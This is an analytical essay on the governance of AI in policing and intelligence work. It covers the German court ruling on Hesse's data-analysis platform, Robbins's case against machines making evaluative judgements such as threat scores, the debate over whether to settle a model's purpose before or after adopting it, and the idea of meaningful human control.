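In 2017, Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and renamed it hessenDATA. The platform linked three previously separate police databases and drew on phone records, seized mobile phones and internal police messages. It did not use data from the domestic intelligence services. Some 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had a nearly identical law but had never used it.

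Hesse's government argued that separate databases, each with its own purpose limits and authorised users, hid warnings of serious crime. It pointed to the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that committed murders across Germany while police forces failed to share information. This is a serious argument against strict purpose limitation, because separating data also prevents investigators from seeing connections.

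The judges accepted in principle that police may use automated analysis. But they held that it interferes with the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which gives people a say over how their personal data is used. The interference affects everyone whose data the software processes, including witnesses and victims. The police must justify it in two ways.

One legal limit concerns the purpose for which the police collected the data. To use data for a new purpose, they must meet a test in German law called hypothetical recollection. Roughly, this means that they could lawfully collect the same data again for the new purpose, by equally intrusive means. The police therefore could not use messages from a phone tap in a murder case to prevent bicycle theft, because no judge would approve a phone tap for that.

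Automated analysis can interfere with a person's privacy beyond the interference caused by collecting the data. Linking thousands of records can reveal things that no single record did, so the analysis needs its own justification even when the collection was lawful. The seriousness of this extra interference depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the methods the law permits. Software that combines phone records with case files to find unknown associates adds a great deal of interference. A search for one licence plate in one database may add none, in which case purpose limitation is sufficient.

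The police may carry out seriously intrusive analysis only when there is at least a sufficiently identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as someone's life. A law can drop that threshold only if it restricts the data and methods so narrowly that the analysis becomes much less intrusive. Lawmakers can therefore permit deep analysis in a few grave cases or shallow analysis in many, but not deep analysis whenever it might be useful. No British or American rule on intelligence data ties the depth of analysis so closely to its purpose.

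Both states' laws failed this test because they allowed broad analysis as a precaution against serious crimes without requiring an identifiable danger. About 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases relied on that power. The court struck down Hamburg's version immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, Hesse's police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, endangering lives or the state. They had to explain in writing why the data suited the case, and they could not use information from phone taps, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources. A separate power to analyse data in order to avert a danger survived because the complaints against it were inadmissible.

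The ruling also requires the legislature itself to write the basic rules on data and methods. The legislature can leave technical details to the authorities, but they must document and publish the general criteria they adopt. Britain's secret list of operational purposes would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The judges warned that machine learning systems can move so far from their original programming that people struggle to follow their results, and that the state could then lose control of them. But because of how the complainants had argued their case, the court did not decide whether the existing procedural safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems. Hamburg had tried to avoid the issue by calling its method "interpretation" instead of "analysis", partly to signal that it did not involve autonomous evaluation by self-learning algorithms.

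Because the right comes from Germany's constitution, the national security exclusions in EU law do not limit it. DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by the country's data protection authorities, calls on both police and intelligence services to observe the ruling's requirements. An intelligence service's analysis of German residents' data may therefore face a strict proportionality test even where the AI Act does not apply.

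Further rulings are likely. In June 2026, GFF, a civil liberties organisation that supported the original complaints, had two more complaints pending against police data analysis rules in Bavaria and Hesse. These could let the court decide what safeguards self-learning analysis needs.

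## The case for deciding the purpose before adopting the technology

Most American, British and European rules assume that an agency may give a task to a model, then regulate the data, the approvals or the checks on the output. A few, such as the EU's ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling, forbid the task itself. In his 2021 thesis, Robbins argues that every state should first decide which tasks to delegate, because it cannot otherwise keep meaningful human control over machine learning in counter-terrorism.

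### Safeguards that come too late

Robbins objects mainly that states apply powerful new tools to border checks, intelligence collection and targeting first, and look for safeguards afterwards. The usual proposals are lists of ethical principles, software that explains its outputs, and machines with some form of moral reasoning built in. All of these leave the choice of task unexamined. Robbins calls this "putting the cart before the horse", because a government that wants to predict who will become a terrorist may go ahead as long as it follows the principles or adds an ethics module.

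Robbins compares this with security cameras. Societies ban CCTV from children's bedrooms, rather than allowing it and then writing rules to protect the children's privacy, because they recognise that a bedroom is the wrong place for a camera. Stricter rules about who may watch the footage would not change that. Robbins wants governments to ask, before they write rules for a model, whether it is acceptable for a model to decide whom to shoot, who is a terrorist, or who in an airport is "suspicious".

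Some American policy fits his description. Under NSPM-11, agencies begin with the technology and look for missions it could improve. The 2024 framework was closer to the order he wants, because agencies first had to justify using AI for a high-impact task.

The comparison with bedrooms works because almost everyone already agrees about them. Because people disagree about watch lists and airport screening, Robbins also needs to explain what makes a task unsuitable for a machine.

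### The argument step by step

That account changed a little over time. In the thesis, Robbins argues that machines should not produce outputs that require an explanation, and suggests at the end that these are evaluative outputs with serious moral consequences. The later article, *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), has a simpler rule: machines should not evaluate. The following steps are reconstructed from both works, and Robbins does not set them out in this form.

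1. People control an output that could seriously harm someone only if they can judge the reasons for it or check it independently.
2. An opaque model does not give its reasons in a form that people can judge.
3. Nobody can check an evaluative output independently, because no fact settles whether it is right.
4. People therefore do not control the evaluative outputs of opaque models.
5. No later safeguard supplies the missing reasons or the missing check.
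6. A state that wants to keep control must therefore rule out such tasks before it adopts a model for them.

Whether a decision needs a justification depends on what is being decided, whoever makes it. Robbins gives the example of his daughter, who doesn't have to explain why she suddenly starts to dance but does have to explain why she hits her brother. Putting someone on a no-fly list restricts that person's freedom, so an analyst would have to justify the decision, and it still needs a justification if another process replaces the analyst. A good record does not provide one. If a sniper who had never killed a civilian shot a child, nobody would accept the sniper's record as a reason for the shot.

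A model may not need to explain its output if the output can be checked independently. Software that classifies a photographed mole as cancerous cannot explain its answer, and dermatologists find it hard to describe what a cancerous mole looks like, but a biopsy shows whether the classification was right. Robbins therefore accepts an opaque model here if it outperforms doctors. He notes that one such model did worse on dark skin. This is a serious fault, but testing can reveal it without an explanation from the model.

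No test can confirm that a person is suspicious in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. In an interview with Delta, the Delft university newspaper, Robbins contrasts two camera systems. One reports that a person is loitering, which could mean staying within a two-metre area for more than two minutes. Anyone with the recording and a watch can check whether the system was right. The other reports that a person is suspicious. Nobody can establish whether that is true, so nobody can calculate how often the system is right.

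The 2025 article adds two reasons that do not depend on testing: machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and a machine that evaluates can change people's values. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, points out that "suspicious" combines a description, such as a solitary person in a ski mask, with the judgement that this is bad. Whoever applies the word also decides which descriptions deserve that judgement. If a camera system often flagged people for praying in public, guards might start to treat prayer as a warning sign, even though no official had decided that it was one.

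Some legal scholars doubt that opacity should matter so much. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, questions the argument that machines cannot replace human decision-makers because they cannot explain themselves. Cox also describes a rival view, that people have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Robbins could answer that nobody can measure which decisions about suspicion are better, but nobody can establish how often human analysts' suspicions are "correct" either. The case for preferring analysts must then be that they can give reasons and take the blame.

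The argument depends heavily on its fifth step, that no later safeguard helps. Robbins considers human reviewers too prone to bias to be a reliable remedy, and he thinks that giving machines moral reasoning would hand them the decisions that people most need to control. The remaining safeguard, explanations, is the most promising because it would supply what an opaque model lacks.

### The dilemma about explanations

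Robbins first argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that requiring models to be explainable would not give people control. The thesis develops this argument using the example of a watch list.

Suppose an agency spends millions on making its watch-list model explain each result. The model lists one person because he is Muslim, lives in a poor neighbourhood and likes *The Godfather*. An analyst should reject this listing, because the film is irrelevant and the other reasons just single out poor Muslims. The model lists someone else for frequently using the word "jihad" in online forums, downloading a terrorist magazine and often communicating over the encrypted service Telegram. Robbins allows that these reasons together may justify the listing.

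To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst must already know which reasons are acceptable. But if the agency knows this, it could write those reasons into an ordinary program, which would apply them openly, and would not need machine learning. If the agency does not know, the analyst has no standard for judging the explanation. Robbins compares this to a model that explains every brushstroke of a modern painting. The explanation might be interesting, but no agreed list of reasons justifies a brushstroke. Buijsman, who reviews the debate, reads Robbins as giving "a resounding 'no'" to the question of whether most machine learning needs explanations.

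One objection is that people can recognise a good reason without being able to list and weigh all of them. One of Robbins's own examples supports this. A police officer tells a court that a convicted terrorist is likely to reoffend, and the judge asks why. The judge may accept the label if the officer replies that the prisoner threatened new attacks while in custody, but should reject it if the officer replies that the prisoner is dark-skinned and looks menacing. The judge can assess these reasons without a complete list of acceptable ones, and nobody would conclude that a simple program could have replaced the officer.

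Rules for weighing reasons are even harder to write down than the reasons themselves. Robbins says that religion and a poor neighbourhood could help justify a listing if many other factors were present, but not by themselves. Analysts must therefore judge the factors in combination. Twenty yes-or-no factors produce more than a million combinations, and an analyst can assess the one in a particular file without having a rule for the rest. A points system would avoid listing every combination, but someone would have to justify the points.

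Sometimes there may be no correct weighting to write down. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons do not always favour one option, even after someone has weighed them. Suppose a service has one surveillance team and two suspects. The evidence against the first is strong but points to a small attack, while the evidence against the second is weak but points to a massacre. Sensible officers could choose either. A written rule would settle the choice in advance, and a trained model would settle it through its weights, perhaps without anyone noticing there was a choice.

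Other philosophers think that explanations help. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that someone must often be directly responsible for a decision that AI supports, and that a system that gives reasons is often the best way to make this fair. In their example, which Kozlovski retells, a personnel manager, Herbert, rejects an applicant because biased software recommended it. If the software had shown that it was counting the applicant's race and sex against her, Herbert could have overruled it without a complete theory of good hiring. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* also bases its case for explanations on what decision-makers need.

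Robbins answers part of the objection. He accepts that an explanation might reveal a reason nobody had thought of, such as a suspect's searches for a material not on any list of concern. He argues that the right response is to find out whether the material is useful for making bombs. If it is, analysts can use that knowledge themselves or add it to a conventional program. The model has helped to discover a reason, but its explanation did not justify putting this person on the list.

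This works well for a single new fact but does not help with judgements that no one can turn into a formula. Robbins offers a better reply in his 2020 abstract, where he proposes that the machine report "loitering" and "solitary" and that a person decide whether this amounts to "suspicious". The person can then use judgement that nobody could write down, while the machine supplies only what someone can check. Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that written rules could always replace machine learning, but not the conclusion that machines should not evaluate.

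Robbins also argues, more practically, that the explanations may not be accurate. When he wrote, methods for explaining complex models offered only educated guesses about what had produced a result. A language model can now write a fluent justification for any score, but the justification is one more output and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the score. This matters even when the result is right. In another of his examples, a chess player makes the best available move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is good, but the reason for it is bad, so the player's advice about the next move would be unreliable.

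### Four outputs that test the line

The ban on evaluative outputs is useful only if people can tell which outputs are evaluative. The table applies the distinction to four outputs that a security service might want.

| Output | Can someone check it? | Where the value judgement lies |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a knife in this bag" | Yes, by opening the bag | In deciding what to do about the knife |
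| "This face matches a person on the watch list" | Usually, by establishing who the person is | In the decision to put that person on the list |
| "This person scores 0.83 for radicalisation" | No | In the score itself |
| "These five points matter in these 200 messages" | The points, yes, but what the summary left out only by reading everything | In the choice of points |

Robbins uses baggage scanning as an example of an opaque system that people can accept. Nobody knows how the scanner recognises a weapon, but staff can open a flagged bag to check. They can also measure how many weapons it misses by scanning bags with known contents. The system remains acceptable as long as its output is specific. If the scanner flagged "dangerous items" instead, someone would first have to decide whether knitting needles count.

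A face match is also factual, but it can still do harm. Robbins told Delta that face recognition works quite well for white middle-aged men and terribly for women and people of colour, who may therefore face more interviews at airports. An officer can correct the mistake, but only after stopping the traveller. Even a correct match depends on the judgement that put the traveller on the watch list. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) allows machines to carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but not to make their own. By that standard, the match is acceptable if a person really decided to list the traveller. But if an official approved another model's suggestion without examining it, the factual match would put an evaluative output into effect.

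The radicalisation score is the clearest case for a ban, though an agency might try to redefine it as a factual claim. It could say the score measures how closely someone resembles people whom analysts have marked as radicalised. Testers could check that, but they would be measuring agreement with the analysts, including any prejudices the analysts had. Or the agency could say the score predicts a conviction for terrorism within five years. That is a factual prediction, but nobody can verify it in time to decide what to do, and such convictions are too rare to provide many test cases. In both cases, an officer who sees "radicalised" on a screen will read more into the word than the tests established.

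The arms-smuggling tool has a milder version of the same problem. Its flags depend on which messages analysts once marked as "relevant", and relevance is partly a judgement. But two analysts would rarely disagree about whether a message about a crate of rifles is relevant, while they might well disagree about whether an angry sermon is a sign of radicalisation. The difference between factual and evaluative outputs is therefore one of degree, and someone would have to decide how much agreement is enough for a ban to work.

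Summaries are the hardest case. A summary of a suspect's messages could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the message in which the suspect backs out of the plot. An analyst can find the omission only by reading all 200 messages, which defeats the purpose of summarising them. Applied strictly, Robbins's rule would forbid a model from choosing what matters in a suspect's messages. So would the standard in the 2023 paper on military teams, which also rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision.

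Agencies would give up a lot of useful help if they followed the rule that strictly. They could keep some of it by letting models summarise material that will not affect how anyone treats a particular person. They could also use models to look for what a human summary missed, as the FBI reportedly does with calls to its tip line. This adds points that staff can check and hides nothing from them.

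### The human rights version

The campaign group Privacy International draws a similar conclusion from human rights law. In an August 2025 submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, it argues that governments should not even design AI for counter-terrorism until they have shown that they can comply with existing human rights law. It relies on the principle, from a UN General Assembly resolution, that governments should refrain from using AI, or stop using it, if they cannot operate it in line with human rights law or if it poses undue risks to human rights, until adequate safeguards are in place.

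The phrase "until adequate safeguards are in place" makes this a conditional ban. A state could lift it by showing that a system complies, whereas no safeguard would make an evaluative output acceptable to Robbins. Human rights law also covers factual outputs that his distinction would allow. A model might infer someone's religion from location data, or sexual orientation from browser searches. Such an inference is true or false, so someone could check it, but checking would probably invade the person's privacy again.

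The two approaches also treat suspicion differently. The submission quotes the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who holds that AI assessments are probabilistic and so should not be a basis for reasonable suspicion on their own. That is a weaker reason than Robbins's, because an informant's tip is also only probably true, but an officer can ask the informant how they know.

The submission's starkest example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. At one stage it flagged up to 37,000 people for perceived links with Hamas. Privacy International describes the criteria as broad and opaque, and says they expanded or contracted depending on how the system was trained to interpret such links. On this account, the training helped to settle a value judgement about how strong a person's link with Hamas must be before that person becomes a potential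 target.

The Special Rapporteur launched the resulting position paper at UN headquarters in October 2025. *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism*, a UN note for a later event on the paper, sets out the paper's position that states must not use systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and that security does not justify an exemption. If states accepted this position, it would apply to the intelligence services that the EU's AI Act excludes. At a UN event, Privacy International welcomed the paper and warned that unreliable risk assessments can wrongly flag people as threats.

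In a passage of the position paper that Just Security quotes, the Special Rapporteur also faults the UN Security Council for urging states to use new technologies against terrorism with too little regard for the risks to human rights. Privacy International gives the example of biometric technologies, which Council resolutions legally oblige every UN member to develop for counter-terrorism, even though many countries still lack adequate laws to govern them. In 2021 the UN's own counter-terrorism directorate wrote that legislation establishing safeguards must come before the systems. The obligation to adopt the technology came first, much as Robbins describes, although here it came from outside the states that had to comply.

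Neither the submission nor the position paper binds any government. A state that wants a system will usually judge for itself, often in secret, whether it has demonstrated compliance. It may also have little evidence before anyone uses the system, although trials on old cases could provide some.

### From excluding some uses to fixing every purpose

Robbins moves between the claim that machines should not do some things and the claim that, before anyone can achieve control, "we must first decide what ML should be used for". The comparison with cameras supports only the first claim, because a society can keep cameras out of bedrooms without listing every permitted use of a camera in a car park. The conclusion of the reconstructed argument also excludes just one kind of output, and the argument gives no reason to stop analysts from finding new uses for a translation tool.

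A ban on evaluative outputs limits a system's function, but it does not specify the agency's mission, the legal ground for using data or the purpose of each use. A legislature could pass such a ban once and leave agencies free to experiment with everything else. Similarly, the 2024 American framework prohibited agencies from inferring people's religion from biometric data alone but did not require them to settle every other use of AI in advance.

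General-purpose models make a ban like this harder to apply. An agency can easily buy a translation tool and refuse to buy a radicalisation score. But if it buys a language model, an analyst can get an evaluative output by asking which of forty people seems most dangerous. Someone must therefore check whether the ban covers each new kind of use before it begins. That is more demanding than a short list of forbidden uses, but an agency could still adopt the model without knowing all its eventual uses.

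The claim that every purpose must be decided first needs further support, and the thesis offers two possible sources. One is democratic consent. Robbins holds that the people whom counter-terrorism is supposed to protect must help to legitimise the tasks that a state delegates, which they can hardly do if nobody has named those tasks. But voters might reasonably approve a broad range of uses and ask for regular reports on them. Privacy International points to a stricter standard for military AI in a 2023 international declaration, which is not legally binding but calls for "explicit and well-defined uses".

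The other source is technical. Developers know how well a model works only under the conditions in which someone has tested it, which is why Robbins wants states to set an envelope for each system. The same is true of factual outputs. An agency that has tested a translation tool only on news reports does not know how well it translates smugglers' slang, so even a harmless change of purpose may require a new test.

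## The case for adopting first and settling purposes through use

Robbins wants states to choose the task before they choose the tool. Many American officials and intelligence practitioners prefer the reverse order, in which an agency gives its staff the best available models, sees how staff use them and corrects what goes wrong. Few officials say outright that purposes can wait, but they imply it in their instructions. In NSPM-11, the White House directs agencies to drive "rapid experimentation and validation across potential applications", which assumes that nobody yet knows which applications will work.

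### Letting analysts find the uses

People who do a job often know best which parts of it a machine could take over. An analyst who reads shipping records all day knows how long it takes to match three spellings of one vessel's name, and might ask a model to do it. The official who bought the model would probably never hear of the problem.

Pentagon staff have found plenty to try with AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Defense One's Google-sponsored page *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* reports that users built more than 40,000 custom agents in the first week after Google's tool for building them arrived on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, had expected a handful. Staff have since deployed over half a million. The platform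 had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Those figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of usefulness. Google sells the tool, and the count doesn't separate agents that people rely on from those they quickly abandoned. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Department for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. Secretary of War Hegseth has given some grounds for this criticism. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he gave Stanley's office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its leading projects, with progress reports at least monthly after that.

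Each of the half million agents involves a small decision about purpose. Reviewing each one for thirty minutes would take about 125 people a full year. Supporters of early adoption can fairly answer that this makes approving every use in advance unworkable, and that most of these agents presumably do routine office work. But someone still has to find the few that affect decisions about people.

Working with a model may also change its users. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) warns that generative AI has begun "quietly rewriting the rules" of how analysts think and decide. If so, an analyst who has worked with a model for a year is no longer an entirely independent judge of whether it helps.

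### The cost of delay

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) argues for adopting new technology quickly. He says the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, and will instead "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct". He credits a "technology-enabled search" with finding the crewman of an American fighter that Iran shot down, though he did not specify whether AI played a part. If a model can find in an hour a warning that would take analysts a week, adopting it a year late could well lead to deaths.

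Others worry about losing ground to rivals. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they know it. The stated aim of the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, is to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system does not quite do what people want.

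Hegseth was writing about a military race, and his reasoning fits some intelligence uses better than others. If China has a model that finds flaws in software, the NSA has a good reason to want one too, but a Chinese model that scored residents' loyalty would give American agencies no reason to score travellers unless such scores worked. Adopting a tool quickly helps only if it works, because a model that sends analysts after the wrong people also delays the search for the right ones.

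Ratcliffe's figures also suggest that having to state a purpose did not cause the CIA's delays. Before he took over, the agency needed up to 24 months on average to acquire a new technology for agency-wide use, and at least nine more to assess its security. It has since cut procedure and let more junior staff decide. It now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months and has made nearly 400 in half a year. Writing down that a model is for translating intercepted messages might take an afternoon. A full assessment of a high-impact use would take longer, but the CIA could do one and still save most of that time.

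### Learning by trying

Developers can't fully predict how a model will behave on an agency's own material, so some experimenting is unavoidable. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* (2021) gives the most careful version of this argument. It criticizes the government for rarely distinguishing small failures, which teach staff something, from large ones that do lasting damage. Officers who expect a congressional hearing after either kind will avoid trying anything new.

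The article's remedy is a common method for assessing risks. Staff estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, then work out how far safeguards would reduce the risk. They compare the remaining risk with what the agency will tolerate, and finally with the risk of doing nothing. A translation model will often get a word wrong, for example, but if a linguist checks the important messages, the remaining risk is small and leaving thousands of messages unread is probably worse. A model that scores people as threats might fail less often and still carry too much risk, since one failure could put an innocent person on a watch list.

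However, people learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. A linguist can compare a translation with the original the same day. If a threat model clears a dangerous person, the agency may learn of it years later or never. If the model flags a harmless person, surveillance will find nothing, just as it would with a careful plotter. An agency therefore learns least from experience about the outputs that can do the most harm. The people harmed while it learns also never agreed to take part.

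Early adoption, as the officials who favour it propose it, still includes testing. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range, and in Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of the memorandum, Nguyen describes its standard as a system that staff test before deployment, monitor while it runs and can cut off when it goes wrong. On this reading, the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) even takes the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same month as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance".

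The weak point, according to Small Wars Journal, is that the memorandum treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of a series of gates. A failed test at a gate stops the project, but in a parallel process staff may have relied on the tool for months before the result arrives. Hegseth's remarks add to the doubt because he listed "test and evaluation" among the areas whose barriers the Department now treats as operational risks. He could have meant removing obstacles to testing or treating the tests themselves as obstacles.

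### Relying on existing law

The fourth argument is that purposes are largely settled already, because the law limits what an agency may do regardless of the tools it uses. If an analyst needs a warrant to read someone's messages, the analyst also needs one to have a model summarise them. The agency's mission and the legal ground for using the data are fixed from the start, and only the system's function and individual uses remain open. On this view, a separate list of purposes for AI would mostly repeat existing rules.

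Horowitz supports part of this case. He welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, which experts from both parties have long wanted, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the idea that purposes can be settled later. He adds that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he thinks this White House has shown over eighteen months that it believes executive power has no constraints. He therefore wants Congress to monitor how agencies use AI.

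Small Wars Journal considers the memorandum's promises on censorship and surveillance among the clearest in any American AI policy, but finds no dedicated mechanism to enforce them. The later governance policy was to include reporting requirements, which could partly fill that gap.

Existing law may not address surveillance that was impractical before AI, such as weekly profiles of every resident of a city. Supporters of early adoption can reply that Congress should legislate once it sees real uses, because a law based on guesses might ban harmless tools and miss dangerous ones. This is sensible when Congress can see the uses, but when they are secret, it depends on agencies reporting them early enough for a law to make a difference.

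### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence has a drawback that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

An agency that buys a translation model can easily drop it in the first month. Dropping it may be harder five years later, when many of the agency's linguists may have retired, other software may take the translations as input, and analysts may have planned their work around getting results in minutes. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, envisages an even more tightly connected system, in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another.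 Such a system might well be faster, but it would leave fewer natural points at which to stop and ask what a model is for.

Both sides face the dilemma. Settling every purpose early means deciding when people know least, which may lead them to forbid something valuable or approve something harmful, while waiting may mean learning what they needed to know too late to act on it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and Ratcliffe's promise to "course correct" could be a version of that.

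Whether an agency can reverse course depends on what it is trying to change. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that a large department can replace a supplier within a year, and the Department has made this easier by signing agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House. But replacing one model with another leaves the function in place. To give up machine translation, an agency would need to have kept some linguists in practice, and to abandon a threat score, it would have to find every file and list the score had influenced. Officials who want to adopt first would have a much stronger case if they paid from the start for the ability to stop using AI for a function.

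### How a practitioner might decide what to delegate

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, defines intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026. This definition is a useful starting point for deciding which work to hand over. Decision-makers hand "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't do the work firsthand. For example, a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits someone who can. The service does the sensing by collecting information and the sense-making by processing it.

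On that definition, an analyst who gives work to a model is passing on a job that somebody else has already delegated. One test is therefore whether the analyst has the same reason to delegate that the policymaker had. An analyst with ten thousand hours of intercepted audio clearly does, because no team could listen to it all. But a policymaker can also ask the analyst how they know something, and expects an answer. The analyst can check a disputed passage of a transcript against the recording, whereas if the model decided why a smuggler had changed routes, the analyst would have to defend reasoning they had not done.

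CIA officials draw roughly the same line. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that deputy director Michael Ellis promises AI "coworkers" that will help with basic tasks but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". In GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, the agency's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, says that AI speeds up processing while people take on the risk and decide the intent. Yet Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and he expects staff eventually to run teams of AI agents. Writing a report usually means choosing what matters, which is hard to separate from thinking, so the CIA's line may already be moving as its staff use the tools.

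### Four stages of adoption

Adoption has at least four stages, though much of the argument about whether purpose or adoption should come first treats it as a single event. An agency buys a model, tries it on test data such as old cases, tries it on live data, and then makes it part of routine work. The risk to other people differs greatly between these stages.

Suppose an agency buys a language model to translate intercepted messages. After three months, an analyst notices that the model's output also includes notes on the writer's tone, and suggests using it to score, from 0 to 1, how likely each sender is to be planning an attack. The agency first tests the idea on 500 closed investigations. It then scores current messages but hides the results from analysts, so it can later compare them with what investigators found. Next it shows the scores to a few analysts, and eventually every analyst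 uses them to decide whom to investigate.

Neither side has set out its position stage by stage, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Stage | Purpose first | Adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase for translation | State the purpose and rule out unacceptable tasks, including threat scoring | State a broad need and make sure the model suits it |
| Threat scoring on closed cases | Decide first whether a machine may do this at all | Treat it as an experiment, with no operational purpose yet |
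| Live data, scores hidden | State the purpose, the legal ground and an end date | Confirm the legal ground and name an accountable official |
| Live data, scores shown to some analysts | Require everything that routine use would require | State the purpose and assess the risk |
| Routine use | Permit only a stated and tested purpose, which for Robbins could never be threat scoring | State the purpose, test for it and keep monitoring |

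Hiding the scores protects people less than it seems to, because software still processes their messages for a new purpose, which needs a legal ground. The agency would also be in an awkward position if the model gave someone a score of 0.97 and nobody was allowed to see it. If a person with a high hidden score carried out an attack, officials would face enormous pressure to show analysts the scores, whether or not the trial had found them reliable. An agency should therefore decide before the trial begins what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

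The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Robbins's argument does not require an agency to list every use of a translation model before buying it, and an agency can experiment with a model without acting on untested scores. Practitioners who favour early adoption often narrow the task themselves. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, recommends piloting AI on "discrete intelligence analysis problems", and a chapter of the podcast Intel at the Edge is titled "Experiment Widely, Adopt Specifically". Just Security recommends that agencies consider risk when they acquire a system, when they deploy it and while it runs. Both sides could therefore accept that somebody must state a purpose for a model, and test the model for that purpose, before its output can affect how an agency treats a particular person.

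They would still disagree about the trial on the 500 closed cases. A supporter of early adoption would see it as an easy way to find out whether threat scoring works. Robbins would reply that it can show only how often the model agrees with earlier analysts, and that a good result would make it seem respectable to give a machine a task that no machine should perform. They also differ over who may stop the project when its sponsors ask to show analysts the scores. NSPM-11 leaves that decision to the agency's own leaders, who may be the people who wanted the scores.

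## The case for control through limits set in advance

Both sides of the argument about adoption could accept that someone must state a model's purpose before its output affects anyone. But a written purpose does not by itself give people control over a system that reads thousands of messages overnight with nobody watching. Several philosophers argue that limits set in advance can still amount to control, and they begin by explaining what control requires.

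### Responding to reasons, and having someone to answer

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts its two conditions from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently, and if the person accepts that process as their own. The first requirement rules out actions driven by a severe phobia, and the second rules out actions that result from brainwashing.

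For machines, the tracking condition requires the system to respond to human moral reasons. The tracing condition adapts the idea of accepting the process. It requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it and to realise that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts were different, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a model that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It classified new pictures well, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The arms-smuggling tool could go wrong in the same way. If most of the relevant messages in its training data came from speakers of one dialect, it might do well in tests while detecting only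 the dialect.

Robbins's example of a researcher who downloads extremist magazines for a thesis on counter-terrorism shows what tracking requires of designers. A model that receives only downloads and searches cannot distinguish the researcher from a plotter, however much it is trained. The agency could add university records to the inputs, but it would then have to collect data on every student to clear a few. Or it could restrict the output, so that the model reports only the downloads and a person finds out the reason for them.

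Restricting a system's output to a fixed purpose could produce control, because a system with a narrower task has to respond to fewer reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists cannot enter.

Tracing does not require the responsible person to be present when the system acts, but it can fail even when nobody intends harm. Suppose the developers of the smuggling tool know that it misses slang but assume that the agency will allow for this. The head of the unit accepts responsibility for the results but believes that the tool handles slang well. Nobody then both understands the tool's limits and accepts responsibility for its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that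 a system can then be outside meaningful human control even though its makers fully understand its limits.

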